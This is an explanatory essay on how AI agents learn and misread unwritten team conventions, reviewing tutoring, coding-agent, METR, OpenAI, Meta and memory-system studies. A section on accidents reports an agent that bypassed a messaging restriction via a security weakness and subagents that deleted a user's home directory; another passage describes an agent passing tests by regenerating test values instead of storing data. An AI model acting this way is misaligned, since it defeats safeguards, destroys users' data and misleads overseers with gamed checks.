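Researchers gave GPT-4o 320 short conversations in which a child had made a maths mistake, each with a reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. The model had to work out how the experts thought and write it down as a series of steps. The researchers compared its guide with a three-step guide that earlier researchers had developed from interviews with four expert tutors.

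People who had never tutored maths then read one of the guides, or none, and replied to new mistakes. GPT-4o scored their replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring. Without a guide, novices scored 0.84 points below experts on average. The gap was 0.43 points with the interview guide, and it disappeared with the guide based on the conversations. With a guide that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations, the gap was 0.48 points, so the conversations had provided something beyond the model's general knowledge.

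The conversation guide's advantage over the interview guide was in caring. The two did not differ significantly on usefulness, which here meant helping the child find and correct the mistake. The conversation guide told tutors to acknowledge the child's effort and end with encouragement, while the interview guide listed encouragement among many options. The conversation guide's format may also have helped, because when the researchers limited GPT-4o to three steps, its guide did no better than the interview guide.

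These results suggest that an agent should ask what a label means but study examples to learn how experts make a judgement. The consultancy's version history may contain similar pairs of an author's draft and the lead's corrected version, but the consultancy has about forty reports, far fewer than the 320 conversations in the study.

### When the agent doesn't know there is anything to ask

The decision rule fails when an agent doesn't suspect that a name has a local meaning. It then estimates its chance of error as near zero, so it won't ask even to avoid a 200-minute mistake. This is less likely with a strange label. If the consultancy had used "_q7" instead of "_ok", which looks like ordinary English, the agent would have known that it didn't understand the ending.

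Several tests suggest that agents are bad at noticing this kind of gap. Vague terms were the hardest of the three problems in ClarEval. GPT-4o solved 6.7% of the tasks that contained one, compared with about 10% when the goal or a condition was missing. Like private labels, words such as "fast" and "clean up" leave a sentence that looks complete. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) found that models struggled to tell complete instructions from incomplete ones, although asking improved their results by up to 74%.

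*A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) measured how much of the necessary information coding agents had gathered before they wrote any code. The agents were best at working out the purpose and scope of a task. Codex covered only 42% of the points about what the data meant, the category closest to the question of what "_ok" means.

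Some gaps appear only after work has begun. *HiL Bench* hides problems that an agent can discover only by exploring. When models had to decide for themselves whether to ask, no leading model recovered more than a fraction of the performance it had with full information. Scale AI's follow-up, *HiL-Dynamics*, gives "the one thing the PM [product manager] never wrote down" as an example of such missing context.

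CONTRA's test can't solve this problem by itself, because it can only assess a question that a model has already proposed. Fang and colleagues also built a tool that reviews the work afterwards. A second model examines the request and the finished code, without the first agent's report, and lists the choices that the request left open. In a trial on 40 small tasks, 116 of the 262 choices that the tool listed came only from this second review, so it can find assumptions that the first agent never reported. But a second model with the same general knowledge may also interpret "_ok" as approval and not list that choice.

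One remedy is to estimate the risk from past experience in the office instead of from how familiar a name looks. If one in twenty ordinary-looking labels has had a surprising meaning that would change what the agent did, the chance of error is 5%. That is high enough to justify asking before sending a report to a client, but far too low for tasks where a mistake would waste 10 minutes. The agent also needs to ask only about labels that affect the task, since separate questions about forty labels would take 200 minutes.

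The agent could instead ask one broad question, such as whether any names in the folder have a special meaning. This takes little effort, but the account manager has used "_ok" for so long that she may not think to mention it. She is more likely to give a useful answer if the agent asks, "Does _ok mean that finance has approved the figures?"

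## Reports from companies and developers who use agents

Some people who build AI agents or work alongside them have published reports on how they dealt with unwritten conventions in real workplaces. These reports cover things that experiments leave out, such as disagreements between colleagues and ten-year-old projects. But many of the writers have a reason to think well of their own system, and few made a comparison that could show what caused an improvement.

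### What people who build agents report

Between February and May 2026, Lyu and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build software engineering agents at 12 organisations, and they then surveyed 80 practitioners. Interviewees said that developers often knew a project's conventions and the reasons behind its design but hadn't written them down, so better search didn't help. One participant said they would ask the developer why the code was written that way, "but the model has no way to ask".

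That was true of one team's system. Other teams in the study had set up their agents to pause when they lacked knowledge. A developer then found the person who had it and turned the answer into instructions. In the survey, 83.5% of respondents rated passing such gaps to people as effective, and 83.8% said the same of turning recurring knowledge into reusable files, such as project rules and troubleshooting guides. These were the highest ratings among twelve practices. The lowest, 53.9%, was for handing the maintenance of poorly understood code back to AI.

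The ratings are still only opinions. Interviewees had proposed some of the twelve practices rather than used them, so respondents may have rated things they had never tried. Everyone in the study builds agents, which gives them a reason to believe that an agent's remaining problems can be solved. Of the 20 interviewees, 15 worked at large technology companies, where somebody's job may include keeping such files up to date, but a consultancy of eight people probably has nobody to do that.

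### When colleagues give different answers

Asking a person and writing down the answer both assume that the team has one answer. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of four members of a scientific team that used an agent to plan its analyses. The agent asked structured questions one at a time, and the team often gathered around the screen to answer them together. On one occasion, three people gave three different answers to the same question.

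If the agent had asked only one team member, it would have received a clear answer and no sign that the others disagreed. Because the whole team was in the room, the agent's question led them to argue about the answer and settle on a new convention. Much of the discussion never reached the agent's records, so someone who opened the plan later could see what the team had decided but not always why.

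The same doubt applies to the invented consultancy. Suppose the account manager says that "_ok" means finance has approved the figures, but the authors think it means the report is ready for review. At the costs assumed earlier, it is worth asking a second person before sending a report if the first has more than a 2.5% chance of being wrong. This assumes the second person would reveal the mistake, which the finance lead is more likely to do than another account manager.

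Lindley and colleagues also studied seven members of a machine learning research team. The team members often believed they were working towards the same objective, then found at a meeting that they had different ideas about priorities or what would count as success. Agents made this worse by producing more code and analysis between meetings than any one person could follow.

The researchers' third case was their own shared workspace, which held written goals, specifications and 186 meeting transcripts. Their agents consulted the goals first, but people changed their minds in meetings and while drafting, and often didn't update the goal files. An agent could therefore work from an old goal even when its files contained the team's latest thinking.

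Lindley and colleagues call these cases illustrative, and the cases can't show how often coworkers disagree. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI assistants, and they used its Copilot to help analyse the interviews. Still, they mostly report difficulties, including their own, and Microsoft has little commercial reason to exaggerate those.

### Whether missing context slows developers down

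Of the 20 people Lyu and colleagues interviewed, 16 said that agents had made their programming faster, and none said slower. A trial at METR gives a reason to be careful with such reports. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. The researchers measured the effect as

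S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

so a negative S means that AI saved time. Beforehand, the developers forecast that S would be −24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had been −20%. In fact it was +19%, so they had been slower with AI and hadn't noticed. The raw difference was even larger, at 34%, but the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder and the researchers adjusted for that.

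Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found some evidence for five. One was that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge of the project. The others were the developers' optimism about AI, their familiarity with the projects, the projects' size and complexity, and the AI's unreliability.

The evidence for unwritten knowledge was what developers said. One compared the AI to a new contributor and said it didn't choose the right place for its edits. Another said the model didn't know that a certain line had to stay because of a "weird case of backwards compatibility", and that such things were very hard to explain to it. The researchers often asked about causes they already suspected, which may have encouraged these answers. They describe their whole analysis of causes as speculative.

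The five explanations also overlap. Someone with five years on a project works quickly alone and also knows many things that nobody has written down. Each of these is a reason to expect AI to help experts least. The trial did find more slowdown on tasks of a kind the developer knew well, but either explanation could account for that.

One developer, by contrast, learned of a helper function in a project's code by asking the AI how the project tested deprecated features. Even a regular contributor may not know all of a project's practices, and an agent can find those that appear in the code.

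METR gave five issues from one of its internal repositories to outside contractors who didn't know the project, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. METR also tried AI agents from 2024 on the same issues. The agents did about as well as expected given how long the contractors took, but worse than expected given the maintainers' times.

Five issues from one organisation are too few for a reliable ratio. The maintainers may also have been faster for other reasons, such as already having the right software installed. The contractors presumably spent some of the extra time reading code, which an agent does quickly. But the comparison shows that even skilled people can be very slow without local knowledge, so some of an agent's difficulties may have little to do with its intelligence.

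The contractors' times help interpret METR's better-known results, which describe AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* advises treating a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. METR designs these tasks to require no knowledge of earlier conversations or familiarity with a project, so they don't test whether a model could work out what "_ok" means.

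### What METR found later

The 19% slowdown comes from a period when developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now far behind current models. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It included 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
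| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero change. METR still thinks that AI was probably saving developers time by early 2026, and that these estimates are too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off.

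In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had raised the value of their work. On average, they estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's trial was measuring a slowdown in March 2025, but it involved only 16 people and measured speed rather than value. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the trial.

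The most recent result comes from METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program that gives an AI model further training. Those who used Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Nobody worked without AI, so the experiment doesn't show how much either model helped. Everyone also had the same task, which probably required little knowledge of any team's habits.

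METR's first trial is therefore a poor guide to current agents. But a faster developer may still lose time to missing context, and none of the later studies measured that loss. An agent could save a developer two hours of typing but put the code in the wrong place, so that she spends twenty minutes moving it. Researchers could measure the loss by allowing AI on every task and adding a short note from a maintainer to a randomly chosen half. If the tasks with notes took less time, the difference would show how much time developers lose to missing context, at least for the things the maintainers thought to mention.

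### OpenAI's data agent

OpenAI has more than 3,500 employees who use its internal data, which fills 70,000 datasets. One of them complained of spending "tons of time" working out how similar tables differ. For example, some tables include people who used a product without logging in, and others don't. In *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent*, Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026) describe the agent they built to answer questions from this data using six layers of context. The last column of the table gives each layer's rough equivalent in the invented consultancy.

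| Layer | What it contains at OpenAI | Equivalent for "_ok" |
|---|---|---|
| Table usage | Column names, links between tables, past queries | File names and a list of the reports sent |
| Human annotations | Experts' descriptions of tables and columns | A note that explains the ending |
| Code | The programs that produce each table | The script that adds the ending, if there is one |
| Company documents | Slack messages, Google Docs, Notion pages | Messages about the reports |
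| Memory | Corrections from earlier conversations | The account manager's answer from last month |
| Live queries | What the tables hold now | The text of the two harbour reports |

The developers found that column names and past queries weren't enough to distinguish similar tables. The code that produced a table was a better guide, because it showed what the table left out and how often it changed. This works well for data that a program produces. If a script adds "_ok" to the consultancy's reports, an agent could read the script to learn what the ending means, but there is no code to read if the finance lead types the ending herself.

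Company documents can explain data that would otherwise mislead. Someone asked an agent why the use of connectors, which link ChatGPT to other services, had dropped in December. The agent replied that people hadn't stopped using them. Because of a logging fault that began on 13 November, the data left out some of the use. An agent with only the table might have taken the drop as real and invented a reason for it.

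Memory is for corrections that the agent would struggle to work out from the other layers. In one case, the agent could correctly select the data for an experiment only by matching a specific string from the experiment's settings. Like "_ok", the string was easy to use for anyone who knew it but hard to guess. Without the saved correction, the agent would have had to look for approximate matches and could have selected the wrong data without getting an error.

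Xu and colleagues illustrate the benefit of memory with two screenshots of an agent that was asked how many logged-in people had used ChatGPT's image generator on each of the past 30 days. Without memory, the agent was still working after 22 minutes and 41 seconds. With memory, it finished in 1 minute and 22 seconds because its memory included which tables to use.

This is one question, and the developers presumably chose it because the difference was striking. A single run can mislead, as Griffiths found when she repeated her test of an instruction file. The screenshots also don't show whether the quick answer was right, and a wrong memory could make an agent just as fast.

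OpenAI could have published better evidence. The team continuously runs a set of test questions, with correct queries written by hand, to catch mistakes. Running the same tests with each layer switched off would show how much that layer contributes. Instead, the post says the layers dramatically reduce errors but gives no figure. The post is also partly an advertisement, since it mentions that customers can buy the tools used to build the agent. Its description of how the agent works is more useful than its claims about performance.

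The agent also asks for clarification when a request is unclear, but if nobody replies, it makes a reasonable assumption and continues. If a user asks about business growth without giving dates, for example, it might use the last seven or 30 days. This behavior suits data analysis better than sending files. The agent states its assumptions with the answer, so a user who wanted a different period can ask again, but the consultancy can't take back a report that its client has already read.

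### Meta's 59 guides

One of Meta's data-processing systems had more than 4,100 files in three programming languages, and adding one data field meant changing six parts that had to stay consistent. Agents guessed how the parts were connected and often wrote code that ran but was subtly wrong.

The engineers then had AI agents study the system before giving them work on it. Eleven analyst agents divided the files between them and answered five questions about each section: what it sets up, how people usually change it, what makes it fail, what else depends on it, and what undocumented knowledge its comments contain. Other agents turned the answers into 59 guides of 25 to 35 lines each and checked them. Together, the guides recorded more than 50 patterns that weren't obvious from the code.

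Dozens of values in Meta's code are marked "deprecated". In most software, that word means programmers should stop using something because a later version will remove it. At Meta, nobody may ever delete these values, because that would break compatibility with the format programs use to store or exchange data. An agent asked to tidy the code could easily delete them because of the label.

This is perhaps the closest real parallel to "_ok" in the company reports, since an ordinary word leads an outsider to do the wrong thing. The rule has a technical reason, though, so it isn't quite a convention. In another pattern, which was closer to an arbitrary name, one stage of the system gave a field a temporary name and a later stage renamed it. If an agent used the wrong name, the step that generated code failed without an error message.

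Meta's engineers say that these patterns had never been written down and existed only in engineers' heads. But the agents found evidence of them in code and comments. The same method would have missed anything that engineers only told one another. The company reports that its guides cover 100% of the system, which means that every section has a guide, not that the guides contain everything the engineers know.

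In preliminary tests on six tasks, agents with the guides used about 40% fewer tool calls and tokens. The engineers don't say how many times they ran each task or whether the finished code was better. An agent might make fewer tool calls because it knows where to look or because it stops too soon. The guides' quality scores rose from 3.65 to 4.20 out of 5, but AI agents gave those scores. Meta also reports that some work now takes about 30 minutes instead of about two days of research and conversations with engineers, though the two figures may not be for comparable jobs.

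These results show that agents can recover a good deal of unrecorded knowledge from a large private system, though they don't settle the dispute over whether instruction files help. The engineers might learn how much the agents missed by asking a few experienced colleagues what newcomers get wrong and checking the answers against the guides.

Meta also runs automated jobs that check the guides every few weeks for gaps and for references to files that have moved. Checking whether a label still means the same thing is harder than checking a file's location.

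### The right file name in the wrong folder

People also misread their own files. *Model management to support systems engineering workflows using ontology-based knowledge graphs* (Ryś, Lima and colleagues, 2025) describes a project to build a sensor system for a drivetrain, the parts that carry power from a motor. The engineers tried many mathematical models of the sensors and kept each approach in its own folder. Two folders, "2D lateral only cross coupling" and "2D only lateral acceleration", each contained a file named "kinematic estimator 2D residual", but the two files needed different inputs and had different parameters.

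The team used the file from the wrong folder. The name was correct, so nobody noticed until the model produced strange results. The team then lost about two weeks looking for a mistake inside the model.

The team wasn't new to the project, but folder names that had seemed clear at first stopped making sense as people tried more combinations. The team hadn't agreed on a naming convention, because nobody knew how the work would develop. No AI agent was involved, but one that asked what "kinematic estimator 2D residual" meant might have received a confident answer that was true of only one of the two files.

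An agent might do better than the engineers here by comparing the files, since it could quickly see that two files with the same name had different contents. But it would need a reason to look for a second file, and it would still have to learn which approach the team wanted. In the consultancy, an agent should at least check whether another client's folder also contains a file named harbour_v2_ok.

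The team first solved the problem by moving all the models into one folder, then began a spreadsheet of versions and conclusions. Ryś and colleagues say that their own software, which links each file to the reasoning behind it, would have prevented the mistake. It might have, but they didn't test this, and the software would have helped only if busy engineers had recorded the links. People seldom gain anything by admitting that they lost two weeks, so the account of the mistake is more convincing than the claim about the software.

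### When agents do damage

Two of the people Lyu and colleagues interviewed described more serious accidents. In one, an agent in a live system ran into a restriction on broadcasting messages. It spent nearly an hour writing scripts, found a security weakness and got around the restriction. In the other, an agent started several thousand smaller agents, which ran out of context space, lost their instructions and deleted a user's home directory, the folder that holds their own files.

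The first agent ran into the restriction and worked around it, and the others lost instructions they had been given. Neither accident came from misreading a name, so explaining the team's labels wouldn't have prevented either one. Outsiders can't check what happened because the interviewees were anonymous and Lyu and colleagues describe each event in only a sentence or two.

To blame an accident on an unwritten convention, an investigator would need to know what the label meant to the team, what the agent took it to mean, and whether the agent would have acted differently if it had known the team's meaning. Suppose, in another invented example, that a company has a database named "staging". Programmers normally use that word for a copy on which they test changes before customers see them. But at this company, one large customer began using the staging system during an emergency and never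 moved off it. Everyone on the team knows to leave it alone. An agent that needs to free space deletes the database, and the customer's orders disappear.

A news report that an agent "deleted the wrong database" wouldn't show whether a naming convention was involved. The agent may instead have misread the name, confused two databases or ignored an instruction. If its log shows that it chose the database because "staging" suggested test data, the convention was at least part of the cause. A log that contains only the delete command leaves all these explanations open. The agent's own account afterwards is weak evidence, because a model can produce a plausible reason for an action whether or not that reason caused it.

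The company could have prevented the loss without explaining the name. In the survey by Lyu and colleagues, 80.8% of respondents rated enforcing important limits outside the agent's instructions as effective, for example by restricting what it can access or requiring a person to approve certain actions. Such a limit would have stopped the agent from deleting the database, however it interpreted "staging". But whoever sets the limit has to know that a customer uses the staging system. A new employee might protect the database named "production" and leave the agent free to delete the staging database.

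## How an assistant should treat a convention it has inferred

Even where a company limits what an agent can delete or send, the agent will sometimes have to act on a convention it has inferred. Suppose the invented consultancy's agent has concluded from the version history and some old messages that "_ok" means the finance lead has approved the figures. It has attached harbour_v2_ok to an email to the client. Nobody has confirmed this meaning, and the agent has to decide whether to send the email.

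### What the developers' rules imply

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have each published rules for how their models should behave. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) tells models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. When the intent is unclear, a model should make a safe guess if it can, state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. An agent should also limit the expected harm from irreversible mistakes. OpenAI has since revised the document, most recently in August 2026, but announced no change to these rules for agents in its *Model Release Notes*.

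OpenAI says that sending an email may be difficult or impossible to undo, and it prefers that assistants take reversible actions. In one of its examples, a user asks an assistant to delete old promotional emails and cancel unread newsletters. The assistant should offer to archive the emails instead, and show the user the list of newsletters before it cancels any. The consultancy's agent could similarly save its email as a draft, which the account manager could send with one click after reading a one-sentence note that the agent chose harbour_v2_ok because it took "_ok" to mean finance approval.

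Showing the user a draft may work better than asking an abstract question about file names. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues argue in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) that people can often judge concrete behaviour more easily than they can state the rule behind it. For example, someone may realise that refunds need human approval only after an agent has processed its first four-figure refund. Similarly, an account manager who has stopped noticing "_ok" may still notice that the wrong report is attached to a draft. But she may also approve the draft without looking, and OpenAI warns that too many trivial confirmations can train users to approve everything.

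Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on judgement. Its lead authors, Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, want Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to meet standards that users haven't stated and might not mention even if asked about their goals. For instance, a programmer probably doesn't want Claude to switch to another programming language. At the consultancy, "send only approved figures" is one such standard.

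People leave such standards out because they seem too obvious to mention. Krentsel and colleagues describe an agent that had to speed up a data storage program. It made the program six times faster by regenerating the test's predictable values instead of storing them, and the result passed every correctness test. Nobody had thought to specify that the program must actually store what users give it.

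Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to choose the most plausible interpretation of a request and to ask when there is genuine ambiguity, though they also count unnecessary questions during simple tasks as a fault. But an agent that is confident of the wrong meaning of "_ok" won't see any ambiguity, so it won't ask. Askell and Carlsmith accept that clear rules make more sense than judgement when mistakes are severe or when judgement may be unreliable. Both conditions seem to apply when an agent sends a client financial figures based on a guess. A company could reasonably add a rule that an agent must not rely on an unconfirmed convention when it sends something outside the company.

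Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* should guide the company's models from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) says that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task, and that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. So if an agent knows that a report needs approval and can't get it, it should leave the report unsent. But this ranking doesn't help the agent decide whether "_ok" in a file name shows approval.

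In this case, all three companies' rules would probably have the agent check with a person before the first report goes out. They differ more if the manager only wants a copy for herself. OpenAI's rules then favour sending the file and stating the assumption, while Anthropic's favour simply sending it. Microsoft's ranking gives little guidance, since a wrong internal copy hardly threatens human control. OpenAI and Anthropic both admit that their models don't always follow the rules, so a team shouldn't count on its agent to check.

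### What people do and what they approve of

Suppose the finance lead confirms that "_ok" means she has approved the figures. The agent may still learn something harmful from the folder. The version history shows that on Fridays, when the lead is away, account managers add "_ok" themselves and send the reports. An agent that learns from behaviour could correctly learn this pattern and start adding "_ok" and sending the reports for them, even though the consultancy's policy still requires the lead's approval.

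*A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (1990), by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues, distinguishes descriptive norms, which are what most people do, from injunctive norms, which are what most people approve or disapprove of. The two can push people in opposite directions. In a later experiment at Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona, Cialdini's team left marked pieces of fossil wood beside the paths and varied the signs. Visitors took nearly 8% of the pieces after reading that many past visitors had removed wood, and less than 2% after reading a request not to remove it.

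A team's records mostly show what people did. The finance lead may have complained about Friday reports every Monday for a year, but spoken complaints won't appear in the version history. RepoNorm, the system that collects norms for coding agents, partly addresses this problem by labelling each norm as required, recommended or observed. The consultancy's agent can use the Friday habit to interpret old files, but it shouldn't treat an observed habit as permission to skip the approval. An account manager may be right when she tells the agent that everyone does it, but she can't waive a check that belongs to the finance lead.

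Habits like this can develop without anyone deciding to break a rule. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how NASA and its contractor came to accept damage to the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. The engineers hadn't expected hot gas to erode the seals. When it did, in 1981, they investigated and concluded the seals still had a margin of safety. They then treated some erosion as normal, and when later flights came back with more, they compared it with what they had already accepted. A seal failed on a cold morning in January 1986, and all seven people aboard Challenger died.

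Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. She argued that the people involved were mostly following their organisation's procedures, and that each decision looked reasonable to them at the time.

A late report matters much less, but past success can mislead an office in the same way. If one unapproved report in fifty contains a serious error, the chance that twenty in a row cause no trouble is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. An agent that found twenty Friday reports and no complaints would have only weak evidence that skipping approval is safe.

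Until she gets used to it, a new colleague might ask why nobody checks the figures on Fridays. An agent that learns the team's habits in its first ten minutes loses the advantage of seeing them as a newcomer. It can partly make up for this by comparing what people do now with the original rule and mentioning any difference.

The Friday shortcut may have some merit. Some written policies are unworkable, and clients may get their reports on time only because colleagues ignore this one. The agent doesn't have to decide whether the shortcut is justified. It can decline to add "_ok" itself, explain why, and offer to message the lead. It also shouldn't search the folder to compile a list of colleagues who use the shortcut. OpenAI's rules forbid a model to appoint itself an enforcer of laws or morality, and colleagues would hate being policed.

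### How to store a learned convention

Once someone has explained "_ok", the agent should save more than its meaning. Krentsel and colleagues recommend that developers make important assumptions explicit, monitor them and track their versions. A useful record for the invented convention might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | "_ok" at the end of a file name means that the finance lead has approved the figures |
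| Evidence | The lead's answer to a question, and 14 files that she renamed herself |
| Scope | Client reports in the shared folder, but not the design team's files |
| Exception | Account managers sometimes add the ending on Fridays without approval |
| Purpose | To keep wrong figures from reaching clients |
| Confirmed | By the finance lead, on 3 November 2026 |

Without the scope, an agent might take "_ok" to mean approval on a design file, where it means something else. The name of the person who confirmed the claim matters if colleagues later disagree, because the lead's word should count for more than an agent's guess from the same 14 files.

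*Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared store of such records for all of a company's agents. Each record has a name, a source and a single rule, divided into when it applies, what to do and why. One example, from a finance directive, requires every purchase request to have a valid cost centre (the unit whose budget pays) so that the company can trace its spending. Software extracts possible rules from documents and looks for duplicates and conflicts, and an expert decides what to accept. The core record has no field for a date or for who confirmed it. When an agent begins a task, it receives only the rules that apply.

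The researchers tested the idea on ten invented purchase requests, running each four times. The invented company had 11 purchasing rules spread over five documents, plus four irrelevant documents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled 30% of the requests correctly without any of this material, 80% when it received passages from a search of the documents, and 95% with the shared store. GPT-4.1 scored 30%, 70% and 88%.

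One request shows why the store did better than the search. An employee asked for notebooks without giving a cost centre. The search looked for passages similar to the request, but the finance policy about cost centres had little in common with a request for notebooks, so the agent created the order without seeing the rule. An agent that searches for text resembling "send the finished report" could miss a note about file endings in the same way.

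The test was very small, and the researchers, who work for the software company SAP, wrote the documents and the correct answers themselves. They didn't test the obvious alternative of giving the agent all nine documents, because they considered that unrealistic for a large company. All the rules were in writing, so the results don't show how well the store would work for conventions that an agent has inferred.

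*Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes the memory system GitHub built for its coding assistant. An agent that notices a convention while working saves it with references to the lines of code that support it. Before relying on that memory, another agent opens those lines in the current code and saves a corrected version if they contradict it. Unused memories expire after 28 days. In GitHub's own trial, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests when it had memories and 83% when it didn't. The difference is sizeable, but GitHub sells Copilot, and the trial doesn't show how many of the useful memories were about conventions.

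GitHub's check suits facts visible in the code. If a script adds "_ok", the consultancy's agent could save a reference to the script and reread it each time. If the lead types the ending herself, the agent can confirm that her explanation is still in the chat but not that it is still true, so it eventually has to ask again.

How soon depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose that conventions in this office last two years on average and are equally likely to change at any time. The chance that one has changed t months after someone confirmed it is then

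p(t) = 1 − e^(−t/24)

Under the earlier assumptions, the agent should ask before it sends a client a report if its chance of error is above 2.5%. By the formula, the chance of error reaches that level after about 18 days. For a report that the manager wants only for her own reference, the threshold was 50%, so the same answer would last nearly 17 months. A single expiry date for every memory will therefore be too late for some uses and needlessly early for others. The agent can also watch for easily noticed signs of change, such as a new script in the folder or a new finance lead, which should shorten either period.

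### Recording approval outside the file name

The consultancy could avoid some of these questions if it recorded approval somewhere other than the file name. A name stays the same when someone edits the file, so harbour_v2_ok still ends in "ok" even if the author rewrites the revenue section an hour after the lead approved the file.

Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *StagedWorkspace*, describe a workspace for agents that identifies each version of a file by its hash, a short code that a program calculates from the contents. If anyone changes a single cell of a spreadsheet, the hash changes too. The workspace holds the current files, W_t, and searchable copies of their contents, each with the hash of the version it came from. When the hashes no longer match, the workspace marks the copy as stale until software has processed the file again. It also works out what has changed since the start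 of the task:

Δ_t = δ(W_0, W_t)

Here W_0 is the set of files the agent started with, and δ lists the differences. The workspace keeps proposed changes separate from accepted ones, so a person can review or undo them.

The consultancy could use hashes much as Hua and colleagues do, although they didn't design their method for financial approval. When the lead approved a report, the system would save its hash, her name and the time. Before sending a file, the agent would calculate its hash and look for a match. If the author had corrected a spelling mistake since the approval, the hashes wouldn't match, and the agent could show the lead the changed word and ask whether she still approved. Colleagues could keep using "_ok" if they liked it.

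The experiments tested a different use of the system. On 57 file-editing tasks, three models scored 2.5 to 8.5 points higher out of 100 when they could see a list of their changes before submitting their work. These results don't show whether agents would send fewer unapproved reports, and Hua and colleagues acknowledge that the workspace doesn't eliminate failures involving conventions. The lead would also have to approve reports by pressing a button instead of nodding.

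### Objections to learning from a team

A shared memory can spread one mistake to every agent that uses it. In the test by Kirchdorfer and colleagues, most of the remaining errors were refusals of legitimate purchases, which the researchers traced to a rule saved with too broad a scope. Agents that share a memory will agree even when it is wrong, whereas agents with separate memories might disagree, which could alert someone to the mistake.

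A mistake can also produce its own evidence. If an agent wrongly adds "_ok" to thirty files, the next agent will find thirty more files that seem to confirm the mistake. Agents should therefore not count edits made by agents as evidence, and an inferred convention should stay out of the shared store until a person has confirmed it. A shared store also makes mistakes easier to fix, because one correction reaches every agent. If the system logs which records each action relied on, the team can find the reports that were based on the wrong meaning.

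Someone could plant text that looks like a team custom, which is another reason for a person to confirm any convention that would let an agent share or delete something.

Learning from colleagues' messages raises a harder problem. People who post in a project channel expect their teammates to read what they write, but they may not expect a system to remember every remark and connect it with the version history. An agent looking for the meaning of "_ok" would also find out who skips approval on Fridays. Staff who think the agent might report them will be careful about what they write, as the staff of Garfinkel's clinic were with their files, and the records will become less informative for everyone.

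The team can keep the agent out of private conversations and have it save the convention without the messages that revealed it. But nobody can then check the evidence behind the convention. A reasonable compromise is to save a link that opens only for people who could already read the original message. For a single file ending, asking the account manager is less intrusive than searching a year of chat.

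A team may also come under pressure to change its habits to suit the agent. Managers who have paid for one may tell staff to rename files, fill in status fields and write down what they used to settle in conversation. The staff do the extra work, and they may lose labels that suited them, since private labels are often efficient for the people who share them.

Some of these changes would also help people. A fair test is whether a new colleague would benefit. A reliable record of who approved which version would help her, because she can't tell that from a file name either. Making everyone type "_approved_by_finance" instead of "_ok" would help her little, since a one-line note could explain the short form.

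An agent can change a team's naming convention without anyone deciding it should. If it produces hundreds of files a month, its files can soon outnumber those of eight people, and newcomers will copy the names they see most often. The agent should therefore use the team's own names by default, once it knows what they mean, and let the team decide whether to change them.
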